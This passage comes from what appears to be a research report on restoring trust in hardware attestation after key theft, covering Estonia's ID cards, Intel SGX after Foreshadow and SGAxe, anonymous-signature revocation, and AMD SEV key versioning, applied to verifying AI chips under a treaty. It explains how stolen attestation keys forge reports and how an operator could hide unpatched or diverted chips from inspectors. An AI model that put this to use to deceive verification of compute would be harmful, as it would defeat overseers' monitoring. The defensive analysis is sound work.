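The recovery depended most on the chips having a second algorithm. If they had contained only the flawed generator, an update would have replaced one weak key with another. Replacing the cards would have taken a year or more, and Estonia would have had to either leave weak keys valid or manage without most of the cards during that time. It could also have loaded keys generated outside the chips, but the cards' signatures would then no longer have met the legal standard. RIA concluded that the country would have suffered much more without several cryptographic libraries on the card.

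Most holders could update their cards remotely instead of visiting a service point. RIA says that other countries with the same flaw could neither update cards remotely nor suspend certificates. They revoked the certificates and could not renew them afterwards. In Spain alone, the flaw affected 17 million cards, although people there used them much less than Estonians did. Estonia's newest cards also allow remote updates, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*.

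Estonia also had a register of cardholders. The police could tell from a card's date of issue whether it was vulnerable, and they could check at a service point that the person presenting it was its rightful holder. Neither check depended on the broken keys. For AI chips, an uncompromised endorsement key or a physical inventory could serve the same purpose.

The work involved several organisations. The police issued the cards, RIA looked after their electronic functions, the company SK ID Solutions issued the certificates and Gemalto made the cards. But the final decision belonged to one government, whose cabinet could set a date for suspending the old certificates in a single meeting. Every Estonian service that checked certificates then rejected the old ones.

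The government could also count on cardholders to cooperate, because a forger would have harmed them and they could not use their cards online again until they had updated them. A state that had secretly computed the keys of its own AI chips would have an incentive not to replace those keys.

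## How did Intel restore trust in SGX after Foreshadow?

Unlike Estonia, which had to work out how to renew its keys after it learned of the flaw, Intel had a plan for replacing its processors' attestation keys well before Foreshadow. *TEE*, an Intel presentation (Anati, 2016), describes processors that compute new keys each time a security update raises their version number. In 2018 Intel used this plan to give machines new keys when it patched their microcode, and it marked unpatched machines as out of date. Someone with an old key could then no longer use it to impersonate a patched machine. But within two years researchers had extracted keys from a fully updated machine, and some services continued to accept unpatched machines.

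### Enclaves and the attestation key

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, an area of memory that no other software, including the operating system, can read. The processor encrypts enclave data before sending it to the memory chips, and other software that tries to read an enclave directly gets a dummy value.

Intel wrote some of SGX's more complicated functions as enclaves. One of these, the quoting enclave, holds the attestation key. To attest to a customer's enclave, the processor produces a statement identifying the code that enclave started with and authenticates it with a secret that stays on the machine. The quoting enclave checks this statement and signs it with the attestation key. The signed statement, which Intel calls a quote, is the attestation report that a remote verifier checks.

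The quoting enclave also needs to keep its attestation key when the computer is off, so it encrypts the key with a sealing key and stores the encrypted copy on the disk. *SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, explains that the processor computes sealing keys from its security version number, the identity of the enclave or its developer, and a root secret that Intel fuses into the chip and does not keep. Anyone who learns the quoting enclave's sealing key can decrypt the attestation key.

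### What Foreshadow obtained

To save time, a processor starts work on instructions before it finishes checking whether the program is allowed to run them. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. An attacker can recover data from these traces by timing memory accesses. An earlier attack, Meltdown, used these traces to read the operating system's memory but failed against enclaves, because the processor worked ahead with a dummy value instead of the real data.

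*Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the processor failed to substitute the dummy value. The failure exposed data in the first level of the cache, where enclave data are not encrypted. The researchers could read an enclave's entire memory even if its code had no faults and was not running. Intel had held that enclave developers were responsible for preventing leaks of this general kind, but better code could not have prevented this one.

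The researchers then attacked Intel's own enclaves. They read the quoting enclave's sealing key, used it to decrypt the copy of the attestation key on the disk, and forged quotes with that key. Van Bulck and colleagues report that they could also forge the local statements that enclaves on the same machine use to identify themselves to each other.

Because SGX signatures were anonymous, a thief could use one stolen key for any number of fake machines until Intel revoked it. Intel confirmed that Foreshadow affected all its Core processors with SGX. Two teams had found the flaw independently and, according to Van Bulck and colleagues, told Intel on 3 and 23 January 2018, about seven months before they published.

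### How a patched processor gets new keys

Recovery started with a patch for Foreshadow. According to Anjuna, a vendor of enclave software, the fix required changes to both the microcode and the operating system, and the microcode update raised the processor's security version number.

The processor derives its sealing key partly from the version number, so raising the version number changes the key. It also changes the provisioning key, which the processor uses to identify itself to Intel. Anati explains that the processor derives both keys from fused secrets with a one-way function, so patched machines can compute the keys for older versions but unpatched machines cannot compute the keys for newer ones.

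A chain of hashes is one way to get this property. Suppose a processor can have three version numbers, and H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The hardware computes

K3 = H(root secret), K2 = H(K3), K1 = H(K2)

and gives the microcode only the key for its own version. Microcode at version 1 gets K1. After a patch raises the version to 2, the new microcode gets K2, and can still compute K1 by applying H once more. A thief who stole K1 from the old microcode would have to reverse H to get K2. The thief can copy the patch and study it, but this doesn't help, because the secret part of the calculation happens in the hardware.

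The machine then needs a new attestation key. In the original scheme, one of Intel's enclaves used the provisioning key to prove the processor's identity and version to an Intel server. A second enclave registered a new attestation key with the server, which passed the public part to Intel's attestation service. An unpatched machine could not get a new attestation key by claiming to be patched, because it could not compute the provisioning key for the new version. The patched machine encrypted its new attestation key with its new sealing key, so the old sealing key could not decrypt it.

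In the newer scheme, outlined in an Intel (2024) presentation on TDX, the machine certifies its own attestation key. At each recovery, Intel issues new certificates for the Provisioning Certification Keys of patched machines. In both schemes, the keys behind a report are evidence for its version number, because only a machine with the right firmware could have computed them. Intel therefore describes the process as a way to prove cryptographically that a machine's owner has installed the updates.

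Patched machines can still compute old sealing keys so that owners don't lose data they saved before the update. But with a stolen sealing key, the Foreshadow researchers could decrypt, change and re-encrypt an enclave's saved data, and SGX could not detect the change. A patched enclave that loads old data may therefore be loading something an attacker wrote. The attestation report would not reveal this, since it covers only the enclave's initial code and the platform version.

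All of this depends on the fused secrets staying secret. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, said he had read the root provisioning key from an Intel processor after several years of work, and that the root sealing key was compromised too. The article considers an attack unlikely. In the example above, however, Ermolov would have the root secret and could compute K1, K2 and K3, so raising that processor's version number again would not help.

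### Why verifiers have to refuse the old version

In the last step, the verifier stops accepting the old version. Suppose an operator extracts its machine's attestation key in July and installs the patch in August. The machine now has a new key and passes every check, but the operator can still use the old key to sign reports for a fake machine that appears to be unpatched. Verifiers that accept unpatched machines will accept the fake one, even if every real machine has been patched.

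Intel at first ran the attestation service itself, and says it did so partly to spare customers from tracking many security versions. Intel therefore decided when an unpatched machine's status changed. Customers can now check reports themselves, using signed data from Intel on which versions are current, and decide what to do with the result. The result is often something other than "up to date" or "out of date". For example, Intel gives some patched processors the status "ConfigurationNeeded" if the owner has left on hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. Some flaws also require changes to the enclave's code, and Intel supplies no data from which a verifier could tell whether the developer has made them.

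### SGAxe: keys from an updated machine

In the SGAxe attack of 2020, van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key of Intel's genuine quoting enclave. The enclave had its latest protections, and the machine had every update Intel had published, including the one for Foreshadow. They found another way to read enclave memory, got the current sealing key and used it to decrypt the attestation key, rather than computing that key from an old one. The Foreshadow researchers had used much the same method.

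Intel had tried to fix earlier leaks by having the processor overwrite its internal buffers before an attacker could read them. The researchers found that they could move secret data back into a buffer after the overwrite. They had to turn on a processor feature that operating systems normally disabled, but SGX is supposed to protect enclaves even from an attacker who controls the operating system and can therefore turn that feature on.

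They had told Intel in October 2019, and some of the results became public on 27 January 2020, but Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June. During those 19 weeks, a verifier gained nothing by demanding the newest version, because no patched version was available. It could only stop relying on the affected processors or accept the risk. TCB recovery can't shorten this period, because it can't start until there is a patch.

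The consequences depended on what a service used SGX for. Van Schaik and colleagues looked at Signal, a messaging app, and Town Crier, a system for supplying data to blockchains. More generally, a server that sends secrets to an enclave after checking its quote would be sending them to the attacker, and the attacker could pass off false results as an enclave's. False results are the more important problem for a record of AI training.

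### Services that accepted unpatched machines

Microcode patches usually reach machines through updates to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and each computer maker prepares its own updates. The SGX.Fail study, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, examined six SGX vulnerabilities and found that makers took almost two months after disclosure to release a BIOS update, though some products had the fix before disclosure and others waited several months or never got it.

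A service may choose to accept machines that Intel's service reports as out of date, as CyberLink's Blu-ray playback program, PowerDVD, did. PowerDVD used SGX to keep the computer's owner from seeing the keys that decrypt ultra-high-definition discs. CyberLink could have refused machines with old firmware, but it accepted them because SGX already limited the number of computers that could play the discs, and few people will update their BIOS to watch a film.

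The researchers ran CyberLink's film player on a laptop processor that still had the Foreshadow flaw. They extracted the attestation key, signed their own reports and ran CyberLink's enclave code outside SGX, where they could study it. CyberLink's server could not distinguish these reports from genuine ones and sent the researchers the disc keys. Intel's recovery had given the server everything it needed to refuse this machine, so the failure was in CyberLink's policy. The policy was understandable for a film player, since the harm from a mistake is that somebody copies a film.

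The study's other case, Secret Network, is a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private. Every computer in the network held the same master key in an enclave, and a new computer received the key after passing attestation. In August 2022 another group of researchers published AepicLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract keys from enclaves. A patch and the attack code were available, but Intel did not plan to complete its recovery until 7 March 2023. Until then, its attestation service might keep accepting unpatched machines to give owners time to update.

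The SGX.Fail researchers bought a machine with the flaw, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions, and extracted the master key. With it they could have decrypted every private transaction since the chain began. They told the developers, who closed the network to new computers on 4 October, eight weeks after the flaw became public. On 2 November the developers reopened it to processor types without the flaw. Intel brought its recovery forward to 29 November, although popular servers and desktops would not get their updates until January.

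Anyone who had joined during those eight weeks could extract the key later, offline. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the computers registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but an attacker could also have prepared without registering on the blockchain. Recovery let the network admit patched machines again, but it could not make the old transactions private, because they had been encrypted under a master key that an attacker might already have. The researchers suggested that the network freeze registration automatically whenever somebody announces a new flaw, without waiting for Intel.

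### The 12-month gap

Intel now makes the newest verification data available at once, but only to verifiers who ask for "early" data. Those who use the default setting get the same data 12 months later. The dates for the latest three recoveries, from Intel, are:

| Recovery | "Early" data | Default data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

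In October 2026, a verifier on the default setting therefore still uses the data for recovery 20. Until February 2027, it will treat a TDX machine without the February 2026 fixes as up to date, even though Intel has published descriptions of the flaws.

Intel gives the same reason as it does for grace periods in general, that a sudden change could cut off many customers. Some fixes are also awkward to install. Several in recovery 20 count in attestation only after the owner installs a new BIOS and restarts the server. For others, the operating system can load the microcode while the machine is running, but the owner has to shut down all enclaves and restart them. Recovery 21 needs only an update to the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines, and a suitably equipped host can install it without a restart, so a year seems hard to justify for that kind of fix.

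Different valid versions of Intel's data were once at most six weeks apart, according to *Act now* (Beekman, 2025). In the March 2024 recovery, the old data stayed valid for up to six months, and Intel extended this period to 12 months for the November 2024 recovery. Beekman works for Fortanix, which raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

His objection concerned verifiers who checked only that Intel had signed the data. Intel's signature was valid on both the old and the new data, so these verifiers could not tell which they had. An operator could leave its machines unpatched for a year after a flaw became public, present the older data, and pass the check without the customer knowing.

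In response, Intel began publishing signed lists of evaluation data numbers in April 2025. The number goes up by one with each recovery and appears in the data the verifier checks a report against. The verifier can now get the latest list and reject data whose number is lower than the verifier's policy allows. It should get the list directly from Intel, because an operator trying to hide missing patches could supply an old list as easily as old data.

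The numbers also help operators who are neither fully up to date nor a year behind. In March 2026, for instance, "early" data came from recovery 21 and default data from recovery 18. An operator who had installed the fixes for recovery 20 would have failed a check against the early data, and a check against the default data would not have shown that the newer fixes were installed. A verifier can now request the data for number 20 specifically. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, gives a similar example and presents the changes as a way to give customers more choice.

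So a careful verifier can see the gap, but Intel hasn't closed it. Customers who never change the default setting still get year-old data, and they probably know the least about the problem. Treaty inspectors would have no good reason to use the default, since the operator could exploit every extra month.

Verifiers that choose "early" data are exposed to Intel's mistakes, which verifiers on the default setting may never notice. For recovery 19, the early data required a BIOS update on some processors when loading the microcode from the operating system should have been enough. Scott_R_Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* attributes the error to an oversight in mid-May 2025 and announces a correction for August. Some properly patched machines therefore did not get the best result for nearly three months, which could look like a violation in a treaty between rival states.

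Further recoveries are likely. Intel's table still ended at number 21 in June 2026, but Intel says in an advisory on its Xeon 6 server processors that it plans another recovery. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) announced fixes for high-severity TDX module flaws that could let an attacker gain privileges or obtain confidential information.

### When Intel stops servicing a processor

Intel services each processor for only a limited time. It first ends free updates, after which it may offer extended servicing for a fee. At a later point, which Intel calls the End of Servicing Lifetime, it stops issuing updates and no longer assesses whether newly discovered flaws affect the processor.

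According to Intel, the processor can't get any positive attestation result starting with the first recovery after that date. This is the case for verifiers who use "early" data or the newest evaluation data number. Verifiers on the default setting presumably see the change a year later, as with other changes. The owner cannot fix this, because there is no newer firmware to install.

Refusing these processors makes sense for most customers, because a chip's last version number is weak evidence of safety if nobody is still looking for flaws in it. But the chip can still do all the work it did before, and its key may never have leaked. Under a treaty, a state could own thousands of working machines whose reports the other side would have to reject because Intel's end date for servicing them had passed. The parties would have to pay for longer servicing if Intel offered it, agree to replace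 the machines, or find some other way of checking them.

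## How can a stolen key be revoked when signatures are anonymous?

When a key leaks from a single chip, the maker normally adds that chip's certificate to a revocation list. This is impossible with anonymous attestation, because a report contains no certificate or serial number for the verifier to look up. The SGX keys that Foreshadow exposed were used to make anonymous signatures of this kind. Cryptographers have found ways to exclude a stolen key without identifying the chip, but these methods require either the key itself or a report known to be false, and the verifier may have neither if the thief is careful.

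### Why the chips cannot share one key

The simplest way to make chips indistinguishable would be to give them all the same private key. But if somebody extracted the key from one chip and published it, verifiers could no longer tell real chips from fake ones, as Camenisch (2007) points out in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*.

The industry group that writes the TPM standard first tried an intermediary, called a Privacy CA. The TPM uses its endorsement key to show the intermediary that it is genuine, and the intermediary certifies a new attestation key that doesn't identify the TPM. Revocation is easy because the intermediary can remove an endorsement key from its list or refuse one that is used for suspiciously many requests. But the intermediary has to take part in every transaction, and if it shares its records with the verifier, the TPM is no longer anonymous.

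*Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) described a scheme, DAA, that doesn't need the intermediary, and the standards group adopted it. *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007) extended DAA with further ways to revoke a key. Intel used a later version of the extended scheme, EPID, in SGX.

### How a chip signs anonymously

In both schemes, an issuer such as the chip's maker publishes one public key for a group of chips. Each chip chooses a secret number f and sends it to the issuer in a disguised form, which the issuer signs without learning f. To attest, the chip proves that it has the issuer's signature on some secret, without revealing either.

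This alone would leave the verifier with nothing to compare against a list. Each report therefore also contains a number B, called the base, and the number

K = B^f mod p

where p is a large prime that everyone knows. The chip proves that the f in K is the one the issuer signed. If the numbers are large and well chosen, nobody knows a feasible way to compute f from B and K. A chip that picks a new random base for every report also gets a new K each time, so nobody can tell whether two reports came from the same chip.

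Camenisch gives the standard method for proving knowledge of f without revealing it. For example, if p = 23, B = 2 and the chip's secret f is 4, then K = 2^4 = 16. The chip picks a random number, say 9, and sends t = 2^9 mod 23 = 6. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3. The chip multiplies the challenge by its secret and subtracts the result from its random number, which gives 9 − 3 × 4 = −3. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so the chip can send 8 instead of −3. The verifier computes 2^8 × 16^3 mod 23 = 6 and accepts because this equals t.

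Someone who doesn't know f can prepare a t that works for only one challenge. The chip's answer doesn't reveal f because the random number hides it. In a signature, the chip itself computes the challenge as a hash that covers the message, which ties the proof to that message. Proofs that reveal only that a statement is true are called zero-knowledge proofs.

### When the stolen secret is public

If somebody publishes a stolen secret f, or investigators find it in software, the body that manages revocation can add it to a list. The verifier then raises B to the power of each listed secret and compares the result with K.

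Suppose the list contains 7 and 4, and a report arrives with B = 2 and K = 16. The first secret gives 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13 when divided by 23 and doesn't match K. The second gives 2^4 = 16, which does match, so the verifier rejects the report. With such small numbers anyone could find f by trying every exponent, but in the 2007 scheme p has 1,632 bits and f has 208.

This adds no work for the signer and requires the verifier to do one exponentiation (raising one number to the power of another) for each listed secret. The verifier can also test reports it received before the secret was listed and find every one that the key signed. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, present this loss of privacy as a deliberate penalty for the revoked machine. Treaty inspectors could use the test to identify which old records to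 doubt, but it would not separate the thief's reports from those the chip itself had signed with the same key.

### When only a false report is known

Most thieves have a reason to keep the key to themselves. In Brickell and Li's example, a thief uses a stolen attestation key to get film decryption keys from a server and builds one of them into copying software. Investigators who find the software can work out which signature the thief used to get the film key, but they can't compute the secret key f from that signature. DAA can't revoke the stolen key in this case if the thief signed with a random base.

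In EPID, the revocation manager can list the base and the K from that signature, here written B′ and K′. Every chip then has to prove, each time it attests, that its own secret did not produce K′ from B′. It can't simply send B′^f for comparison, because that number would be the same every time and would make the chip recognisable. In the 2007 version, the chip therefore picks a new random number x and sends

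U = B′^x, V = K′^x and W = U^f, all modulo p.

If the chip's f had produced K′, V and W would be equal, so the verifier accepts only if they differ.

Suppose the thief's secret is 4 and the suspect signature used the base 3, so K′ = 3^4 mod 23 = 12. An honest chip whose secret is 7 picks x = 5. It gets U = 13, V = 18 and W = 9, and passes because V and W differ. With the same x, the thief would get W = 18, the same as V, and fail. The thief can't make up another W, because the chip must also prove that it used the same x in U and V, and its certified secret in W.

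This takes much more computation than checking a list of secrets, because every honest chip has to do extra work for every entry. In the later elliptic-curve version of EPID, the signer does three exponentiations per entry and the verifier does two. An undated presentation by Brickell and Li, *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, gives less than 20 milliseconds for signing and less than 10 more for each listed signature, but doesn't name the hardware. At 10 milliseconds each, 1,000 entries would add ten seconds to every report. A chip can do most of this computation before it knows what message it will sign, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work.

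Brickell and Li accepted this drawback because they expected revocation to be rare. They reasoned that if hardware protected the key, only a physical attack could extract it, and a thief would have to repeat the attack for each machine. Foreshadow later extracted such keys with software alone.

The list can also have many more entries than there are stolen keys. Swami (2017) explains in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* that a thief can keep signing until the revocation manager revokes the key. The manager can't tell which of the suspect signatures came from the same key, so it has to list them all. If a thief signed 500 suspect reports with one key, the manager might have to add 500 entries, even though any one of them would be enough to block the key.

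Chips also need the current list of signatures before they sign. A verifier can check an old report against secrets that were listed later, but not against signatures that were listed later.

The 2007 scheme has another option for when the issuer learns that a particular chip is compromised. When a chip joins the group, it gives the issuer a K computed from a base that the issuer always uses. The issuer can later list that K, and other chips prove that it isn't theirs. This would help if an inspector opened a server and found that somebody had tampered with a chip, even if nobody had seen a false report from it. Each entry requires about two exponentiations. The elliptic-curve version that Brickell and Li published in 2010 leaves this option out.

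### Retiring a whole group

If the maker knows that keys have leaked but not which ones, it can retire the whole group. Verifiers stop accepting the group's public key, and the chips have to join a new group. In a group of 10,000 chips, one stolen key would stop 9,999 uncompromised chips from attesting until they joined the new group. Intel avoided some of this disruption by allowing grace periods when it moved patched machines into a new group.

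Brickell and Li also suggest starting a new group when the revocation list grows too long, for instance when it reaches 2 per cent of the group's size. For a group of 10,000 chips, that is 200 entries, which would add at most two seconds to each report at the speed given in their presentation.

Keeping the thief out of the new group is difficult. Under Brickell and Li's procedure, a chip joins by proving that it belongs to the old group and is not on the revocation list, and a thief can prove the same thing if the stolen key has not been discovered. Their presentation suggests having the chip use the issuer's fixed base when it rejoins. If two machines tried to join with the same key, the issuer would see the same K twice, so it could limit each key to one new membership. But the thief might claim that membership before the real chip did.

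After a flaw that could have exposed every key in the group, the issuer therefore needs another way to identify genuine chips. SGX machines proved their identity with new provisioning keys that they computed after a patch. Swami objects that this showed Intel which processor was joining and so removed its anonymity at that point. That loss seems acceptable, because the maker has to recognise its genuine chips somehow, and knowing which chips have joined does not by itself let the maker trace the reports they sign later.

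Smaller groups would limit the damage and keep the revocation lists short, but they would also reveal more about the signer, because the verifier always learns which group the signer belongs to. If each data centre had its own group, every report would reveal which data centre it came from.

The issuer could also replace the group key on a schedule. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes this as one of two proposals for revocation in TPM 2.0, the other being a list that the verifier checks. Each time the issuer changes its public key, it lets only chips that it hasn't revoked update their credentials. A stolen key that the issuer knows about then stops working at the next change, and nobody has to keep it on a list forever. However, uncompromised chips have to get an update every time.

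### A thief who leaves no evidence

None of this helps against a thief who never publishes the key, uses a new random base for every report, and signs only plausible reports. The revocation manager has no secret to list and doesn't know which signatures to suspect. The maker could retire the group, but it would first need to know about the theft.

A verifier can make such a thief easier to detect by setting the base itself, usually as a hash of its own name. A chip then gives the same K every time it attests to that verifier. In the small example, the chip whose secret is 4 always sends 16 to a verifier whose base is 2 and 12 to one whose base is 3. A verifier that sees the same K too often can reject it from then on without knowing f. Camenisch leaves the threshold to each verifier's risk policy.

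Brickell and Li recommend fixed bases for opening accounts, because with random bases a thief could use one extracted key to open many accounts at the same institution. They suggest that a bank could keep one base permanently, while a film-streaming service could change its base every day. Two machines using the same key on the same day would then send the same K.

This reduces privacy somewhat, because the verifier can link all the reports a chip makes under one base, although it still doesn't learn which chip made them. Two verifiers with different bases can't combine their records, which also means that neither can warn the other about a K it has rejected. EPID's list of suspect signatures solves this, because a chip can prove that it did not make a listed signature, whatever base that signature used.

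Fixed bases also expose a stolen key only when it is used too often. If the real chip signs nothing and the thief signs no more reports than the chip would have, the verifier sees nothing unusual.

Swami claims that SGX machines never had unlinkable signatures, despite what Intel said, because the first 128 bits of the base always identified the service that had asked for the report. This claim seems too strong, because those bits would not link two reports from one machine if the rest of the base was random each time.

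### What became of the schemes

Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. Intel said that many products using the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetime, and that newer ones support only the scheme with a certificate for each processor. Swami explains that each machine encrypted its EPID signature so that only Intel could read it, which meant nobody else could check EPID reports. Closing the service therefore ended remote attestation for any processor that supported only EPID, even if nobody had stolen its key.

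According to *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), Intel first designed SGX for client machines whose owners cared about privacy. Cloud customers seldom need a server to be anonymous, and some need to identify it. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* recommends the newer scheme to providers operating where rules forbid anonymity.

TPM 2.0 still supports DAA, in an elliptic-curve version that Brickell and Li describe as EPID without signature-based revocation. A verifier can check these TPMs against a list of published secrets or require a fixed base. But the verifier can't have a TPM prove that it didn't make a suspect signature, so a thief who keeps the key private and uses random bases is as hard to exclude as in 2004.

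Cryptographers are still working on the problem of long lists, mostly so that websites can block abusive users without identifying them. In an early method, each check took a constant amount of work, but Brickell and Li note that every member had to update its key whenever anyone joined or was revoked. In *ALPACA*, Kim, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) designed proofs that stay the same size however long the blocklist is. *ShadowBlock* (2025) says that the work this method requires grows as slowly as possible, but finds that producing the proofs is fairly slow and keeping them synchronised is complicated. A TPM is a small chip, slower than the computer a website's user has for this work.

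### Why a state might want anonymous chips

A state might agree to prove what its AI chips are doing but not want a rival to know where they are. If every report identified the chip it came from, inspectors who had seen some chips' serial numbers during a visit could recognise those chips in later reports. With shipping records or other intelligence, this could help them estimate how many chips each site had and which sites would be most worth attacking. Anonymous reports would show only that some chip in the declared group had run the approved software.

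With random bases, inspectors couldn't count how many different chips had sent reports. Suppose a state has declared 10,000 chips and must send a report from each one every day. Inspectors who receive 10,000 valid reports can't tell whether every chip sent one or 5,000 chips sent two each. In the second case, the other 5,000 could be doing prohibited work, and the state wouldn't need to steal a key.

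A base made from the treaty's name and the date would fix this. Each chip would have one K per day, so the inspectors could count the different values and expect 10,000. The values would change at midnight, so the inspectors couldn't follow a chip from one day to the next. If they proved that a report was false, they could use EPID's signature list to exclude the key behind it on later days as well. The state would then have to explain why only 9,999 chips were reporting.

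The state could still extract the key from one chip, move that chip to a secret project and sign its daily report elsewhere, and the count would be correct. Certificates for individual chips don't prevent this either, but they let inspectors choose a chip from an inventory and ask to see it. With anonymous reports, inspectors could choose one of the day's K values and ask the state to produce the chip behind it. Signing again with the same base could show that it was the right chip. The state would reveal the location of only the chips the inspectors picked, but they would have to give it little time to respond, or it could bring the chip back from the secret project.

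Anonymity would also depend on the chip's maker. Each SGX machine stored an encrypted copy of its EPID key with Intel. Intel said it had not kept one of the two root secrets needed to decrypt the copy, but Swami advises assuming that Intel knew the keys, because it isn't clear that the missing secret was generated inside the processor. A maker that knew a chip's f could recognise every report the chip had ever signed, whatever base it had used. A state that bought its chips from a company in a rival country would therefore have to check how the chips generated and stored their secrets before relying on anonymity to hide the chips.

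## Why did AMD tie its attestation keys to firmware versions, and did it work?

AMD's server processors don't sign anonymously, so a verifier can reject a particular chip once it knows that the chip's key has been stolen. In AMD's first design, a chip's key never changed. In 2019, researchers reinstalled flawed firmware on AMD chips and copied their keys, which remained valid after any later update. AMD's next design gave each chip a different key for every firmware version, so that a key copied from old firmware could not pass for a newer one. This works only if the attacker never gets the root seed from which the chip computes all these keys. Researchers extracted the seed in 2021 by tampering with a processor's power supply, and in 2026 with software alone.

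### The secure processor

AMD's EPYC server chips contain a small processor, separate from the main cores, that starts first and holds keys the main cores can't read. AMD calls it the AMD Secure Processor, and older papers call it the Platform Security Processor.

The best-known use of the secure processor is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which AMD introduced in 2016. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one server, under a program called a hypervisor that can normally read all of their memory. With SEV, the secure processor creates an encryption key for each virtual machine, and the hardware encrypts that machine's memory with it. A later version, SEV-SNP, first appeared in the third generation of EPYC chips, known as Milan, and also detects when the hypervisor alters or swaps the encrypted memory.

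*AMD SEV-SNP*, an introduction from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), points out that the same cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware. SEV-SNP is designed on the assumption that the hypervisor may be hostile but that the company won't physically attack the hardware.

The secure processor first runs the boot ROM, which is code stored in read-only memory. The boot ROM checks AMD's signature on a bootloader stored in a flash chip on the motherboard, and the bootloader then loads the SEV firmware. AMD can update the bootloader and the SEV firmware but not the boot ROM. Anyone who controls the server can rewrite the flash chip, so the signature check is meant to keep out firmware that AMD didn't write. It doesn't keep out old AMD firmware, because AMD's signature on an old version is still valid.

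### One key for the life of the chip

In the original SEV, the secure processor computed its endorsement key from a secret stored in fuses, which are microscopic links in the chip that permanently hold a number once blown. AMD certified the public half of the key. The secure processor used the endorsement key to certify other keys, which it used to set up an encrypted channel with the customer. It then sent a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory over this channel. If the hash was right, the customer sent back a secret, such as the password for an encrypted disk.

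Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied Naples, the first EPYC generation. They found a flaw in how the bootloader checked signatures, used it to run altered SEV firmware, and read the endorsement keys of three processors. AMD had fixed the flaw in newer firmware, but the chip still accepted the older version, so an attacker could always reinstall it.

An operator could install the flawed firmware, copy the endorsement key, and then install the latest firmware. The copy would still match the chip's key, which stayed the same for the life of the chip. A customer could require a minimum version of SEV, but the SEV firmware itself enforced that requirement, so altered firmware could report any version.

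A dishonest cloud company could use a copied key to charge customers for protected virtual machines while running unprotected ones. It might do this just to save money, because a hypervisor that can read customers' memory can store identical pages once, which lets the company fit more customers on each server.

The copied key also endangered virtual machines on other chips. When a cloud company moves a running virtual machine to another server, the first server's secure processor checks that the second has a genuine AMD key, then encrypts the machine's memory for it. An attacker with a key from any one chip could pose as the second server and decrypt that memory, even if the first server had no known flaw.

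AMD told the researchers that an update could make chips reject the key that had signed the flawed firmware. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Rejecting that key would not have been enough, because any endorsement keys already copied would have stayed valid. The researchers gave AMD the three keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates, but AMD could not know which other keys people had copied.

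They proposed computing the endorsement key from the fused secret and the firmware's version numbers. A customer could then ask for a certificate that matched only the fixed version. The change required adding code to the boot ROM, and they warned that nobody could correct a mistake there after the chip left the factory.

### A different key for each version

AMD did something similar in SEV-SNP. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which signs SEV-SNP's attestation reports, depends on a hash chain like the one in the earlier Intel example, but with 256 positions. The chain starts from the root seed, here written S255, and each value is the hash of the one before:

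S254 = H(S255), S253 = H(S254), and so on down to S0.

The chip derives the key for firmware version v from Sv, which it computes by hashing the seed 255 − v times. Newer firmware therefore gets a value from earlier in the hash chain.

Suppose AMD finds a flaw in version 8 and fixes it in version 9. The chip hashes the seed 247 times for version 8 and 246 times for version 9, so S8 = H(S9). As on Intel's machines, version 9 can compute version 8's value, but not the reverse. The operator who copied a key on Monday now has only a version 8 key, which a customer who insists on AMD's certificate for version 9 will reject.

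AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute older keys, so that an operator can report a lower version than the one it is running if other software still expects the lower version.

A real report covers several components with separate version numbers, including the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) worked out from the chip's code how AMD combines these numbers. The chip follows the first component's hash chain, appends a string of zeros to the result, hashes it again, and starts the next component's chain from that value.

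Without the zeros, the key would depend only on the total number of hashes, so a bootloader at version 9 with SEV firmware at version 3 would produce the same key as a bootloader at version 8 with SEV firmware at version 4.

A verifier still has to set a minimum version for every component. The bootloader holds the starting value for the later chains, so a flawed bootloader can produce a key for the highest possible microcode version, even if the processor is running an older one. A report that lists an old bootloader and new microcode is therefore poor evidence of the microcode version.

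Version reporting has been useful for ordinary flaws. After learning that an administrator might be able to load malicious microcode into its processors, AMD released updates and told customers that a virtual machine could use the attestation report to confirm that its host had the fix.

None of this stops someone who has the seed, because they can hash it 246 times for version 9, or 245 times for a version 10 that AMD hasn't released yet.

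### The 2021 voltage attack

The 2021 team got the seed by attacking the boot ROM's check of the public key used to verify firmware. They briefly lowered the secure processor's supply voltage during the check. Most attempts failed, but occasionally the processor wrongly accepted the researchers' public key in place of AMD's and then ran firmware they had signed. They had set this firmware's version number to 255, for which the boot ROM applies no hashes, so they obtained the start of the chain.

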